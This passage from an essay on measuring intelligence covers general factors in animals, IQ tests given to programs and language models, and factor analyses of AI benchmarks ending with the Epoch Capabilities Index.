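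Better evidence would come from seeing which test scores change when one ability, or a suspected cause of g, is altered. If g has a single physical cause, then a drug or an illness that altered it should change scores on all tests together, and most on the tests with the highest g loadings. In that case, training a child's memory for digits should do little for vocabulary, because it would not affect the common cause. On the mutualism model, the benefit of training should gradually spread to other abilities as the child develops. On the process overlap theory, it should spread only if the training improves an executive process, and then only to tests that use that process.

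The historical rise in test scores is a rough experiment of this kind, and it doesn't look like a change in a single cause. Kovacs and Conway report gains of up to 15 IQ points per generation on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning with abstract patterns, but only two or three points in half a century on vocabulary and mental arithmetic. Johnson and her co-authors found a higher loading on g for vocabulary (over 0.8 in all three batteries) than for Raven's matrices (0.67). Some defenders of g conclude that narrower abilities have risen and g has not. They may be right, but if so, large gains on a standard test of reasoning can occur without any gain in g.

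If researchers found the physical property, they could measure it in physical units, with a true zero and no norm group, but it would still be a property that matters for differences between human brains. A language model has no white matter to measure, and a pocket calculator would rank far above a person on the speed of single operations.

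## Animals: comparing minds that cannot sit the same test

Comparative psychologists were the first to seriously attempt to measure intelligence in subjects that can't read a question or follow spoken instructions. They set problems with mazes, smells and hidden food, and treat what the animal does as its answer. Work in this field often conflates the claim that individuals within a species differ along a general factor, as people do, with the claim that whole species do, so that apes, say, rank above monkeys and monkeys above lemurs. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, call the factor within a species g and the factor across species G. The journal published their review with replies from other researchers, several of whom disagreed with it.

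Neither claim follows from the other. Larger mammal species tend to live longer than smaller ones, but among dogs, the larger ones tend to die younger. Likewise, species could rank consistently on G even if no species had a g. Or each species could have its own g while one species was better at finding its way and another at using tools.

### Mice that learn quickly

Matzel, Han and colleagues (2003), in *Individual Differences in the Expression of a “General” Learning Ability in Mice*, looked for g in 56 mice. Laboratory mice are often near-copies of one another, and correlations hardly show up among animals that hardly differ. The researchers therefore chose a genetically varied strain, as *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* explains. Each mouse had five things to learn:

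- to fear a signal that came before something unpleasant
- to hold back from an action that brought something unpleasant
- to find its way through a maze
- to tell one smell from another
- to swim to a platform using landmarks

The five tasks put different demands on the mice's senses and muscles, so a keen nose or strong legs couldn't explain good results on all of them. Mice that did well on one task still tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for 38% of the variance.

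That looks much like the 40% or so that psychologists report for people, but the share depends on the number of tests. If all the tests in a battery correlate equally, then

share of the first component = (1 + (number of tests − 1) × correlation) / number of tests

When five tests don't correlate at all, the first principal component still explains 20% of the variance in scores. A correlation of only 0.225 between the tests raises that share to 38%. Forty tests with the same correlation would give 24%, and they would need a correlation of about 0.38 to reach 40%.

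*How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020), a meta-analysis, found an average correlation of 0.18 between cognitive tasks. If five tasks all correlated at that level, the first principal component would explain 34% of the variance. The 30% to 40% typical in rodents is therefore about what one would expect from fairly weak correlations in a small battery.

Even a weak general factor can be real. Matzel's group later gave 43 mice a similar battery and took 21 other measurements, such as running speed, grip strength and reactions to stress. According to Burkart and colleagues, neither physical differences nor fear explained the general factor. Mice with higher g scores tended to explore more, but drugs that increased exploration did not improve learning. In another experiment, mice with high g scores were better at harder problems, such as working out what a new item meant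 by ruling out familiar ones. Training working memory also raised the mice's g scores, largely by improving their attention. Process overlap theory would predict this, though someone who believes g has a single cause could reply that attention is a large part of that cause.

Two of the published replies offer a more mundane explanation based on harmful mutations. Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch point out that random changes to a complex system usually make it worse. A mutation that affects several abilities will therefore tend to lower all of them, and animals with more of these mutations will do worse at everything. We would then find a g in most species, even one whose mind was a set of separate mechanisms, each evolved for a single job. Ruben Arslan and his co-authors add that people's cognitive scores also correlate with their health and height, which no theory of reasoning would predict.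 They suggest studying genetically uniform strains, in which the correlations should shrink if mutations are the main cause.

### Looking for g in apes

The evidence from great apes is more mixed. Esther Herrmann and Josep Call, in *Are there geniuses among the apes* (2012), analysed how 23 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans did on eight kinds of task, including remembering where food was, using tools and telling quantities apart. A few animals did well across the tasks, but the results did not support a general factor.

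Twenty-three is a very small sample for this kind of analysis. Herrmann and other colleagues had already given the same 15 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children. The chimpanzees' results fitted two factors, one of them spatial, and the children's fitted three, with no general factor in either group. The chimpanzee result is hard to interpret because g is better established in humans than in any other species, and a battery that misses it in children could easily miss it in chimpanzees.

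In 2014, William Hopkins and his co-authors gave 13 tasks from nearly the same battery to 99 chimpanzees and did report a g. It was about 53% heritable, and the results held up when 86 of the animals took the tests again two years later. But the finding depends partly on whether researchers "rotate" the factors, a common statistical step that spreads the shared variance over several factors to make each easier to interpret. Burkart and colleagues note that the unrotated analysis of these data showed a g, but the rotated one appeared not to.

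Noisy measurements weaken correlations, so they could also hide a general factor. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* raises this problem for animal test batteries in general, since researchers seldom know how reliable the tasks are. Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues looked at tasks meant to measure the same ability, inhibitory control (holding back an impulse), and found no clear pattern of correlation even among these. If tests may not measure the specific abilities they target, it is hard to use them to judge how general a mind is.

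Even a well-established g in chimpanzees would differ from the human one. Kovacs and Conway argue in their reply that human g includes vocabulary, reading comprehension and verbal reasoning, which have no counterpart in tests for animals. They think Burkart and her co-authors are really writing about fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on prior knowledge.

### Ranking the primates

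In 2006, Robert Deaner and his colleagues pooled published experiments on 24 kinds of primate, covering nine types of problem, such as reaching food by a detour or picking the odd one out. A single factor fitted the results well, and the great apes ranked above every other group. Burkart and colleagues report a figure of 85% for how well the factor performed, but they describe it in their text as the share of species rankings the factor predicted correctly and in their table as a share of variance.

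Simon Reader and his colleagues instead counted published reports of primates inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving one another. Across 62 species, one factor accounted for 65% of the variance in these five measures, which requires an average correlation of about 0.56 between them, far higher than in the mice. Species that ranked high on this factor also tended to rank high on Deaner's, and both factors correlated with brain size. The agreement between the two factors is the best evidence for G, because counts of reports and laboratory experiments have different weaknesses.

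*Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that three groups (chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchin monkeys) make up 96% of the recorded cases of primate tool use. The pattern holds after correcting for how much researchers have studied each species, but the measure mostly separates these three groups from all other primates. Ludwig Huber, another of the commentators, doubts that tool use is a good sign of general intelligence. Chimpanzees habitually use tools and bonobos don't, yet experiments have not shown chimpanzees to be cleverer.

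Huber also complains that G tends to disappear when researchers themselves test several species with the same methods. In *A Modular Mind?*, Federica Amici and her co-authors analysed how 99 animals from seven species did on 17 tasks and found no support for a single factor. Burkart and her co-authors reply that four of the seven species were great apes, which differ little in G, and that scores for individuals are noisier than averages for species. Both points are reasonable, but if they are right, G is a coarse ranking that can separate an ape from a lemur but perhaps not a chimpanzee from a gorilla.

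G also has the limits of any norm-referenced score. A species' G is its position among the primates in the sample, so it would change if the researchers added more lemurs or left out the apes. Human adults are missing from the ape batteries too. Adults would presumably pass nearly every task and saturate the tests, so Herrmann and her colleagues compared their apes with toddlers.

### Tasks that suit one body better than another

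All these comparisons assume that an animal that fails a task lacks the ability. Scientific American's *Making the Case That Animals Are Impressively Smart* describes a case where this assumption was wrong. Researchers asked gibbons to pull in a banana with a thin stick. Chimpanzees and some monkeys managed it easily, but the gibbons failed and got a reputation for being backward. Then Benjamin Beck noticed that gibbons' hooklike hands, excellent for swinging through trees, are bad at picking up thin objects from a flat surface. He redesigned the task to suit their hands, and the gibbons solved it.

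Rats and mice are a clearer example because researchers have compared them on two versions of one problem. In the Morris water maze, an animal has to swim to a platform hidden just below the surface. Mice learn this less easily than rats. But wild rats burrow near water and often swim, while mice avoid water when they can. According to *Rodent models in neuroscience research*, rats and mice did equally well in a similar maze on dry land. Anyone who had used only the water maze would have concluded that rats have better spatial memory.

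Differences in motivation can also be mistaken for differences in ability. Some studies found that female marmosets and tamarins solve problems better than males. But the females are keener on food, and the males spend more time watching for danger. When researchers accounted for whether the animals were paying attention, the males did just as well. Monkeys may also not bother to remember which of two cups hides the food, since a guess is right half the time. With eight cups, a guess would be right only one time in eight, so they have more reason to try.

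In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail extended this argument to all vertebrates other than humans. He proposed that they do not differ in intelligence, and that every apparent difference comes from "contextual variables" such as perception, movement and motivation. His hypothesis is very hard to refute, because whenever an animal fails a test, someone can suggest another contextual variable to adjust. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, partly agree with him. They find no difference in kind between species, but think that species differ in how much experimenters have to adjust the context before an animal succeeds. The amount of adjustment could serve as a rough measure, although a species could score badly because experimenters had not yet thought of an adjustment like Beck's.

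Some tasks partly control for differences in eyesight, dexterity and appetite. In reversal learning, an animal first learns that, say, a red cup has food and a blue one doesn't. Once it chooses correctly often enough, the experimenter moves the food to the blue cup and measures how quickly the animal adapts. By then the animal has shown that it can see the difference, can move the cups and wants the food. Among marmosets, how long an animal took on the first part did not predict how well it did on the second. Reversal learning was also the task most closely associated with Deaner's G, which makes it less likely that G reflects only eyesight and appetite.

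Passing a test can be misleading as well. A digger wasp measures its burrow before putting in its prey and a larva, which looks like planning, but if interrupted at any point, it starts the whole sequence again. Animals may also pass a test in a different way from people. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions a proposal that animals rely more on learned associations where people would look for a rule. If so, equal scores would not mean equal ability. Researchers who test humans would say the task lacks measurement invariance, meaning it does not measure the same thing in the same way in both groups.

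### Ayumu's numerals

In a few cases an animal has seemed to beat people. The best known is Ayumu, a young chimpanzee in Kyoto who had learned the order of the numerals 1 to 9. In an experiment that Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa published in 2007, a touchscreen showed him five numerals in random places and then covered each with a white square. He had to touch the squares in numerical order. Guessing would succeed one time in 120. Ayumu was usually right, and his accuracy hardly dropped when the numerals were visible for only about a fifth of a second. University students who took the same test did much worse at that speed.

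Alan Silberberg and David Kearns replied in 2009 that Ayumu had had far more practice than the students. When they gave people practice too, those people matched his accuracy. So Ayumu had outperformed human beginners but not exceeded the human range. He was also the best of the chimpanzees in the experiment, so he does not represent his species well. Matching trained people on this test is still impressive for a chimpanzee.

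It is less clear how much of the score reflects memory. In a later study, *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, the animals had to touch numerals such as 5, 12, 13, 16 and 19 in order. They became less accurate with more numerals, even when the numerals stayed in view and there was nothing to remember, so part of the difficulty lay in ordering them. To compare the memory of two species, researchers would have to measure the effect of ordering separately in each and subtract it.

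If people had never caught up with Ayumu, however much they practised, he would have been above the human range on this task, but we would still not know where to put him on a general scale. Arden and Zietsch remark, about ranking species, that an elephant can be smart and still lack the abilities a bat needs. In Herrmann's battery, chimpanzees did about as well as two-and-a-half-year-old children on problems about space, quantity and cause, but worse than the children on social problems.

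Averaging scores across tasks doesn't solve this problem. On a test with two parts, a chimpanzee might score 90 for numerals and 10 for language, and a person 60 and 100. If both parts count equally, the person wins 80 to 50. If numerals count for nine-tenths of the total, the chimpanzee wins 82 to 64. The four scores don't determine which weighting is right, so whoever compiles the test has to choose one.

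## Human IQ tests given to machines

Unlike an ape, a computer can read the questions in a human IQ test, and a simple program can answer some kinds of question. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines that scored close to the human average.

The program had no general method of reasoning and instead searched each question for keywords to identify its type, then applied a rule for that type. If it found "number" and "sequence", for example, it checked whether the numbers formed a series common in IQ tests, such as an arithmetic progression or the Fibonacci series, and calculated the next term. For questions that ask for letters that complete one word and begin another, as in "wi..nt", it tried possibilities from a word list until one fitted, such as "re" for "wire" and "rent".

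The program had no rules for most of the other common types of question, including number matrices, codes, odd-one-out and pictures. Sanghi and Dowe also had to retype most of the questions in a format it could handle. When they couldn't enter a multiple-choice question, they gave the program the average score for guessing, such as a quarter of a point for four options.

With this help, the program averaged 96 on twelve tests. It averaged 105.5 on eight tests by Hans Eysenck, but got only 59, 60 and 84 on three tests from the internet. It did well on tests that relied on mathematics and logic but badly on those that relied on language and general knowledge.

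A program that passes an IQ test may not be intelligent. Sanghi and Dowe suggest that a program can pass one fairly easily because giving the test takes little more than a list of questions with known answers. In a Turing test, by contrast, the judge can follow up on a strange reply.

In 2011 Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, offered to create a unique battery of tests and use it to give a computer an actual IQ, but he doubted that anyone would accept soon. Dowe and Hernandez-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, answered that a program from 2003 had already done quite well on standard tests. But Detterman's challenge was harder, because programmers can't write rules for types of question they have never seen.

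### Tracking AI's puzzles

Language models don't need a separate rule for each type of question. Their best-known IQ scores come from Tracking AI, a website run by Maxim Lott. He uses a public test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, the society for people with high IQs. The test has 35 puzzles in which the test-taker works out which shape completes a pattern.

In *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024), Lott reports that GPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly but got the answer wrong because it had misread the picture. He therefore described every puzzle in words, precisely enough that "a smart blind person" could draw it. GPT-4 then averaged 13 correct answers over two attempts, which gave it an IQ of 85.

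According to Mreža's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026), models that can process images now get the original puzzles, and the others get descriptions of them. If a model refuses to answer, Tracking AI may ask it the same question up to ten times, and scores the latest answer. The published score, an average over recent runs, therefore measures how well a model does when it answers, whereas a person who refused to answer would lose the point.

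xAI's Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro shared the highest score, 145, in an April 2026 ranking. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* gives GPT-5.4 Pro a score of 150 from early that month.

The puzzles are public, so a model's training data may include them or discussions of their answers. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* explains that Lott therefore wrote a second set and kept it offline. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports that in April 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the public set but 116 on the unpublished one. About one person in 120 reaches 136, and about one in seven reaches 116. Training on the public puzzles or their answers could explain the difference, but the unpublished set may also be harder.

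Leaks can't explain all the progress since then, because scores on the unpublished set have risen too. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 136 on it and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 130, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026).

The public test is also too short to separate the best models. If 13 correct answers give a score of 85 and all 35 give about 150, each extra correct answer adds about three points on average. A single puzzle could therefore account for a lead of 145 to 141. On the normal curve, about 3.4 million living people would have an IQ of 150 or more, so the test's maximum score is well within the human range.

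The way Tracking AI presents the puzzles can matter more than any of this. Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* (2026) lists separate scores for several models that took the April test in both forms:

| Model | IQ with puzzles in words | IQ with puzzles as pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | 133 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 141 | 132 |
| GPT-5.3 | 136 | 109 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 133 | 139 |
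| Claude Opus 4.6 | 130 | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scores in the top 3% of people when the puzzles are described in words, but in the bottom 12% when the same puzzles are shown as pictures. GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 73 on the descriptions looks more like a technical fault than poor reasoning, since the related GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 133 on them. Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026) also reports a score of 73 on the public set, compared with 130 on the unpublished set, although it calls the model GPT-5.5 Pro.

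It is hard to say whether pictures or descriptions make the fairer test. Sanghi and Dowe worried that anyone who put a picture puzzle into symbols for their program might be doing too much of the work. A description divides the picture into shapes and names their features, which human test-takers have to do by eye. The norms come from people who saw the pictures, so they don't show how rarely a person would solve 30 puzzles from descriptions.

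### An IQ calculated from benchmarks

Ryan Shea, an engineer and investor, took a different approach with AI IQ, a site that attracted wide attention in May 2026. As VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) explains, Shea doesn't give models an IQ test. He takes their results on twelve existing benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for AI) and groups these into abstract reasoning, mathematics, programming and academic knowledge. He converts each result to an IQ, using a curve that he calibrated by hand, and averages the four areas:

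IQ = ¼ × (abstract + mathematical + programming + academic)

Easier benchmarks, and those whose answers are more likely to have leaked, have lower ceilings, so high marks on them can't raise a model's IQ very far. A model needs results in at least two areas, and missing results lower its score. GPT-5.5 had the highest score in May, about 136. GPT-4 Turbo, the leading model of late 2023, scored about 75.

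Critics complained that they couldn't check the conversion. Shea shows the shapes of his curves but has not published the raw data or the exact formulas. Even if he did, the numbers would not be IQs in the usual sense, because no representative sample of people has taken these benchmarks. FrontierMath, for instance, includes research-level mathematics on which nearly everyone would score zero. Shea's curves are his own estimates of how intelligent a person would have to be to get a given score.

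Taking a simple average is a mistake too, if the result is supposed to be an IQ. Few people are exceptional in four areas at once, so averages vary less than the scores that go into them. If four IQ-type scores correlate at 0.5 with one another, the standard deviation of their average is

15 × √((1 + 3 × 0.5) / 4) = 11.9

An average score of 136 is therefore three standard deviations above the mean, which corresponds to an IQ of just over 145. Makers of human tests avoid this problem by norming the total score as well.

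The most common objection was that models' abilities are too uneven for a single number to summarize. One commentator quoted by VentureBeat said that GPT-5.5 had reached the top of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, but failed half the time on ClockBench, a test of reading clocks.

### What an IQ of 136 predicts

People have uneven abilities too, and psychologists still find IQ useful. Their reasons depend on measurement invariance, which requires that subjects of equal ability have the same chance of passing an item, whichever group they belong to:

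P(correct, given ability and group) = P(correct, given ability)

Psychologists check this by comparing members of the two groups who have the same total score. Suppose English and American children with equal totals do equally well on every item except one about cricket, on which the English children do better. That item partly measures familiarity with cricket, so a psychologist would drop it. If most of the items behaved like this, the totals of the two groups would not be comparable.

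If a person and a language model each score 136 on an IQ test made up of pattern puzzles, both have done better than 99% of people on those puzzles. This is true however the model found its answers, provided that it took the test in the same form as the people in the norming sample and had not already seen the answers.

For the person, the score also supports predictions about other tests. An IQ of 136 is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. Johnson and her co-authors' g loadings were 0.67 for Raven's matrices, a similar test, and just over 0.8 for vocabulary. If the two tests correlate only through g, the best estimate of the person's vocabulary is

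2.4 × 0.67 × 0.8 = 1.3 standard deviations above the mean

or an IQ-type score of about 119. Psychologists can make rougher predictions about school results and job performance in the same way, from correlations that they have measured in people.

These correlations hold for people. They would hold for the language model only if the puzzles drew on the same ability in the model as in people, and if that ability had the same relation to everything else. Nobody has shown this, and the predictions fail in both directions. An estimate of 119 is much too low for the vocabulary of a language model, which has trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. An IQ of 136 wrongly predicts that the model can read a clock, as a person with that IQ almost certainly can.

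The 2003 program is the clearest example of the problem. It scored 108 on one of its IQ tests without understanding the questions or being able to explain any of its answers. IQ tests don't check for these abilities because we can safely assume that a person who scores 108 understood the questions and could explain some of their answers.

A person's score can also suffer from nerves or boredom. In Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered*, a tester describes ChatGPT as almost an ideal test taker, with no anxiety, lapses of concentration or lack of effort. An examiner who sees a low score from a model has to consider other explanations, such as a badly processed image.

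### A human checklist for general intelligence

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by reporting a separate score for each ability. They often start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It has g at the top, about ten broad abilities below that, and some seventy narrow ones at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallized intelligence, which is largely acquired knowledge.

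In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used the CHC model to define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They tested ten broad abilities, weighted equally. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%, with almost no points for storing new long-term memories.

This is a better use of human tests than calculating an IQ, because the separate scores show a model's weaknesses. The total is also closer to a criterion-referenced score than to a rank. But the CHC model, like g, could leave out abilities that everyone shares. The scale also stops at 100%, the level of a well-educated adult, so it can't measure higher ability.

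In *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Reddy (2025) argues that applying the CHC model to language models is a category error, like judging a river's athleticism by its speed. Reddy gave language models questions on four of the CHC model's broad abilities and marked each answer twice, once by requiring an exact match with the expected answer and once by having a language model judge whether it contained the right idea. The two sets of marks correlated at only 0.175, and Reddy concludes that human tests are fundamentally incompatible with language models.

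Reddy's conclusion is much stronger than the evidence supports. In the main example, a model answers that the capital of France is Paris but gets no marks, because the marking requires an exact match with the single word "Paris". A person who wrote a full sentence would also get no marks. A better marking scheme would solve this problem.

The results for knowledge questions contradict the example. Every model scored 100% for exact matches, but the judge gave them only 25% to 62%. An answer that exactly matches the right one must contain the right idea, so the marking was probably faulty. Reddy calls the perfect scores statistically impossible, but the calculation assumes that the models had a 50% chance of getting each answer right. Models that knew the answers would all score 100%. The abstract, however, puts the same scores near zero. The fluid reasoning questions showed no such anomaly,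 and the two sets of marks for them correlated at 0.685.

The IQs in the paper are no more reliable. Claude 3 Opus scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all four abilities under both marking methods, but Reddy gives it an IQ of 85 and GPT-4 an IQ of 99. Gemini 2.5 Flash gets an IQ of 121 from one formula and 81 from another. The first formula requires the mean and standard deviation of human scores, but Reddy doesn't state either.

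The comparison with a river doesn't settle the matter either, because a language model, unlike a river, can succeed or fail at a task, and we can count how often it solves a puzzle. The mistake is to assume that the count implies the same things about a model as it does about a person.

### The case for using them anyway

Familiar tests make comparison easier. AI companies choose which benchmarks to publish, so their announcements are hard to compare, whereas Tracking AI gives every company's models the same puzzles. Most people also know roughly what an IQ of 100 means, but few know how to interpret a score of 40% on FrontierMath. A commentator quoted by VentureBeat found Shea's chart much easier to follow than "another giant leaderboard table".

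Models that score well on the Mensa puzzles also seem to do well on other tests. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 130 on the puzzles in words and about 129 on AI IQ, which relies mostly on mathematics, programming and science. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 141 and 131. The GPT-4 models of 2023 and early 2024 did badly on both. This is only weak evidence that skill at puzzles goes with other skills, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything, and almost any two tests would rank a model from 2026 above one from 2023.

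Researchers have to measure how test scores correlate across models to find out how much a puzzle score predicts, as they have in factor analyses of benchmark results. If the correlations are strong, a model's puzzle score will help predict what else it can do. The number of puzzles solved would predict this just as well as an IQ, which adds only a comparison with people.

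## A general factor among language models, and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Psychologists found g by giving many tests to many people and correlating the results. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac applied the same method to language models, using the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of benchmark results for models that anyone can download. The leaderboard then listed 3,862 models, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025). Ilić and Gignac removed the redundant ones and kept 591. Across 12 benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.73, and one factor accounted for about 66% of the variance.

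The researchers had hoped to find the separate abilities of the CHC model, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but no acceptable version of that model fitted the scores. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), they called the general factor achievement rather than intelligence because it resembled acquired knowledge and they saw little evidence of fluid reasoning. Similarly, a pupil's high marks in every subject may reflect either intelligence or good schooling.

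Other researchers have found much the same pattern. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues analysed only 29 models and found three correlated factors rather than one. Ruan and colleagues (2024) extracted components from seven benchmarks to forecast results on others. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. Kearns used 19 kinds of question from a single benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. Krakauer used five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science).

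| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Share of the largest factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34 | 0.56 | 33% of shared variance |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | | about 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | 72% of shared variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | | 90% |

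The percentages are not strictly comparable, since two of them leave out whatever is specific to each test. Still, most are well above the 40% to 50% that g explains in people. This doesn't mean language models are more general than people. As with g, the share explained depends on how widely the subjects differ, and Kearns's models range from under one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to over 140 billion.

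The factor may not extend far beyond the usual benchmarks either. Haznitrama and colleagues gave up to ten models a version of Raven's matrices. When the puzzles were shown as pictures, the models' scores correlated at only 0.09 with their averages on standard benchmarks. With a sample of ten, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is weak evidence at best. But it is consistent with the gap in Tracking AI's results between scores on puzzles given in words and in pictures.

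### Newer, better read and better drilled

Krakauer points out that models are not a natural population, because each company builds its next model to beat its last one. Improvement from one release to the next can produce a general factor by itself. Suppose release date accounts for 60% of the variance on each of five benchmarks, and nothing else connects them. Every pair of benchmarks then correlates at 0.6, and the first component accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.6) / 5, or 68%, of the variance.

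In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for 47% to 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. He therefore subtracted the time trend from each benchmark and repeated the analysis. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations remained positive. So release date alone does not explain the factor, at least for these 19 models.

Near-copies can also inflate the correlations between benchmarks. Anyone can take a downloadable model, train it slightly further and submit it to a leaderboard as a new one. Suppose a table lists 400 models, all slightly modified versions of two originals. On any two benchmarks, their scores will form two tight clusters, which a straight line fits almost perfectly. If one original was better on every benchmark, all the correlations will be close to 1, even though the sample effectively has only two subjects. Ilić and Gignac removed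 near-copies for this sort of reason, whereas Kearns dropped only the models with incomplete results.

Models also learn from much the same internet text. A model that has learned more of it will tend to know more history and more biology, without needing any ability that the two subjects share. This is close to Thomson's explanation of g, with facts and routines in place of his mental elements, and it fits the word "achievement" well. Developers also know which benchmarks customers look at. A company that trains its models for all of those benchmarks will raise their scores together, whether or not the models improve at other tasks.

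Subtracting a time trend doesn't remove any of these effects. The factor still has some use, because a model that has learned more can usually do more. But the effects weaken the case that the factor measures a capacity that would carry over to unfamiliar problems.

### When size passes for ability

Kearns suspected that earlier studies had mostly measured model size. Size, counted in parameters, explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in scores on the 19 kinds of question, which include spotting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and size explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

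Kearns then added size to the statistical model as an influence on abilities, and replaced the straight line between ability and score with a logistic curve. The dominant factor split into two, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the original factor had been a proxy for size.

That conclusion looks too strong, because Kearns changed two things at once. The thesis also reports a version with the logistic curve but without size, and its two main factors explain 41% and 37% of the variance. So the logistic curve split the factor, and adding size made almost no difference.

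The same thesis has better evidence that size partly explains models' scores. When Kearns subtracted what size predicts from every score, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns also used data from the other models to predict how the best fifth would do on each kind of question. Predictions from size alone had an average squared error of 3.56. Using components extracted from the other 18 kinds of question reduced the error to 1.47, and gave more accurate predictions than size did on all 19 kinds.

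Even where model size explains the general factor, the factor may still reflect real ability, since extra parameters may make a model better at many things, just as bigger engines tend to be more powerful. But it is misleading to present the factor as a discovery about minds when it mostly restates the parameter count, which the developer chose. The factor would also mislead anyone comparing two models of equal size or judging a small model that is unusually good.

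### Has the factor started to break up?

The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to an analysis by period, for which he left out GPQA Diamond:

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He links the fall to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. If models have begun to specialise, a single number will describe them less and less well.

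Four models are far too few to show this, as Krakauer acknowledges. In a sample of four, two unrelated benchmarks are as likely to correlate at 0.9 as at 0, and four unrelated benchmarks would by chance give a first component that explains roughly 60% of the variance. The timing is also a problem, because the share had already dropped to 80% before the reasoning models arrived. When Krakauer added the models one by one to a single growing sample, the share stayed above 90%.

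Saturation could produce the same fall even if the models kept exactly the same mixture of strengths. As the best models approach full marks on a benchmark, their scores bunch together and chance differences matter more. In the second period, the benchmarks correlated at 0.90 on average. If the spread of ability shrank to 30% of what it was and the noise stayed the same, that correlation would fall to about 0.45, close to the 0.43 Krakauer found in the last period.

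His second argument for specialisation is that, after he removes the general factor from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. But the average would have to be about −0.25 even without any specialisation. All five benchmarks contribute about equally to the factor, so removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to roughly zero, which forces the correlations between them to be negative on average.

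The exceptions are MATH and GPQA Diamond, which still correlate at 0.59 after the general factor is removed, and GSM8K and HumanEval, which still correlate at 0.53. Hard reasoning and routine execution may well be partly separate skills in these models, though the sample is only 19 models.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose dropping the search for an underlying trait and measuring generality directly, as average success over a wide distribution of tasks. They are right that an average needs no hidden "intelligence" behind it, but somebody still has to choose the distribution. They also offer a second formula, which scores a model as more general the more tightly its successes cluster along a scale of difficulty. Oddly, under this formula a model that solves every task up to difficulty 4 and none beyond scores an eighth as general as one whose limit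 is difficulty 1.

### From a factor to a scale

Krakauer turned his factor into a score from 0 (Llama 2 70B Chat) to 100 (o1-preview), with GPT-4 at 58. This is a norm-referenced scale, so a better model would either score above 100 or force him to rescale all the scores. The scale also requires every model to have been tested on the same five benchmarks, which becomes impractical as old benchmarks saturate and developers stop reporting them.

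The research institute Epoch AI publishes a scale that copes with both problems, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. It resembles the logistic model of item response theory, but with whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each benchmark also has its own slope, which is steep if its problems are about equally hard and shallow if they range from easy to very hard. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing.

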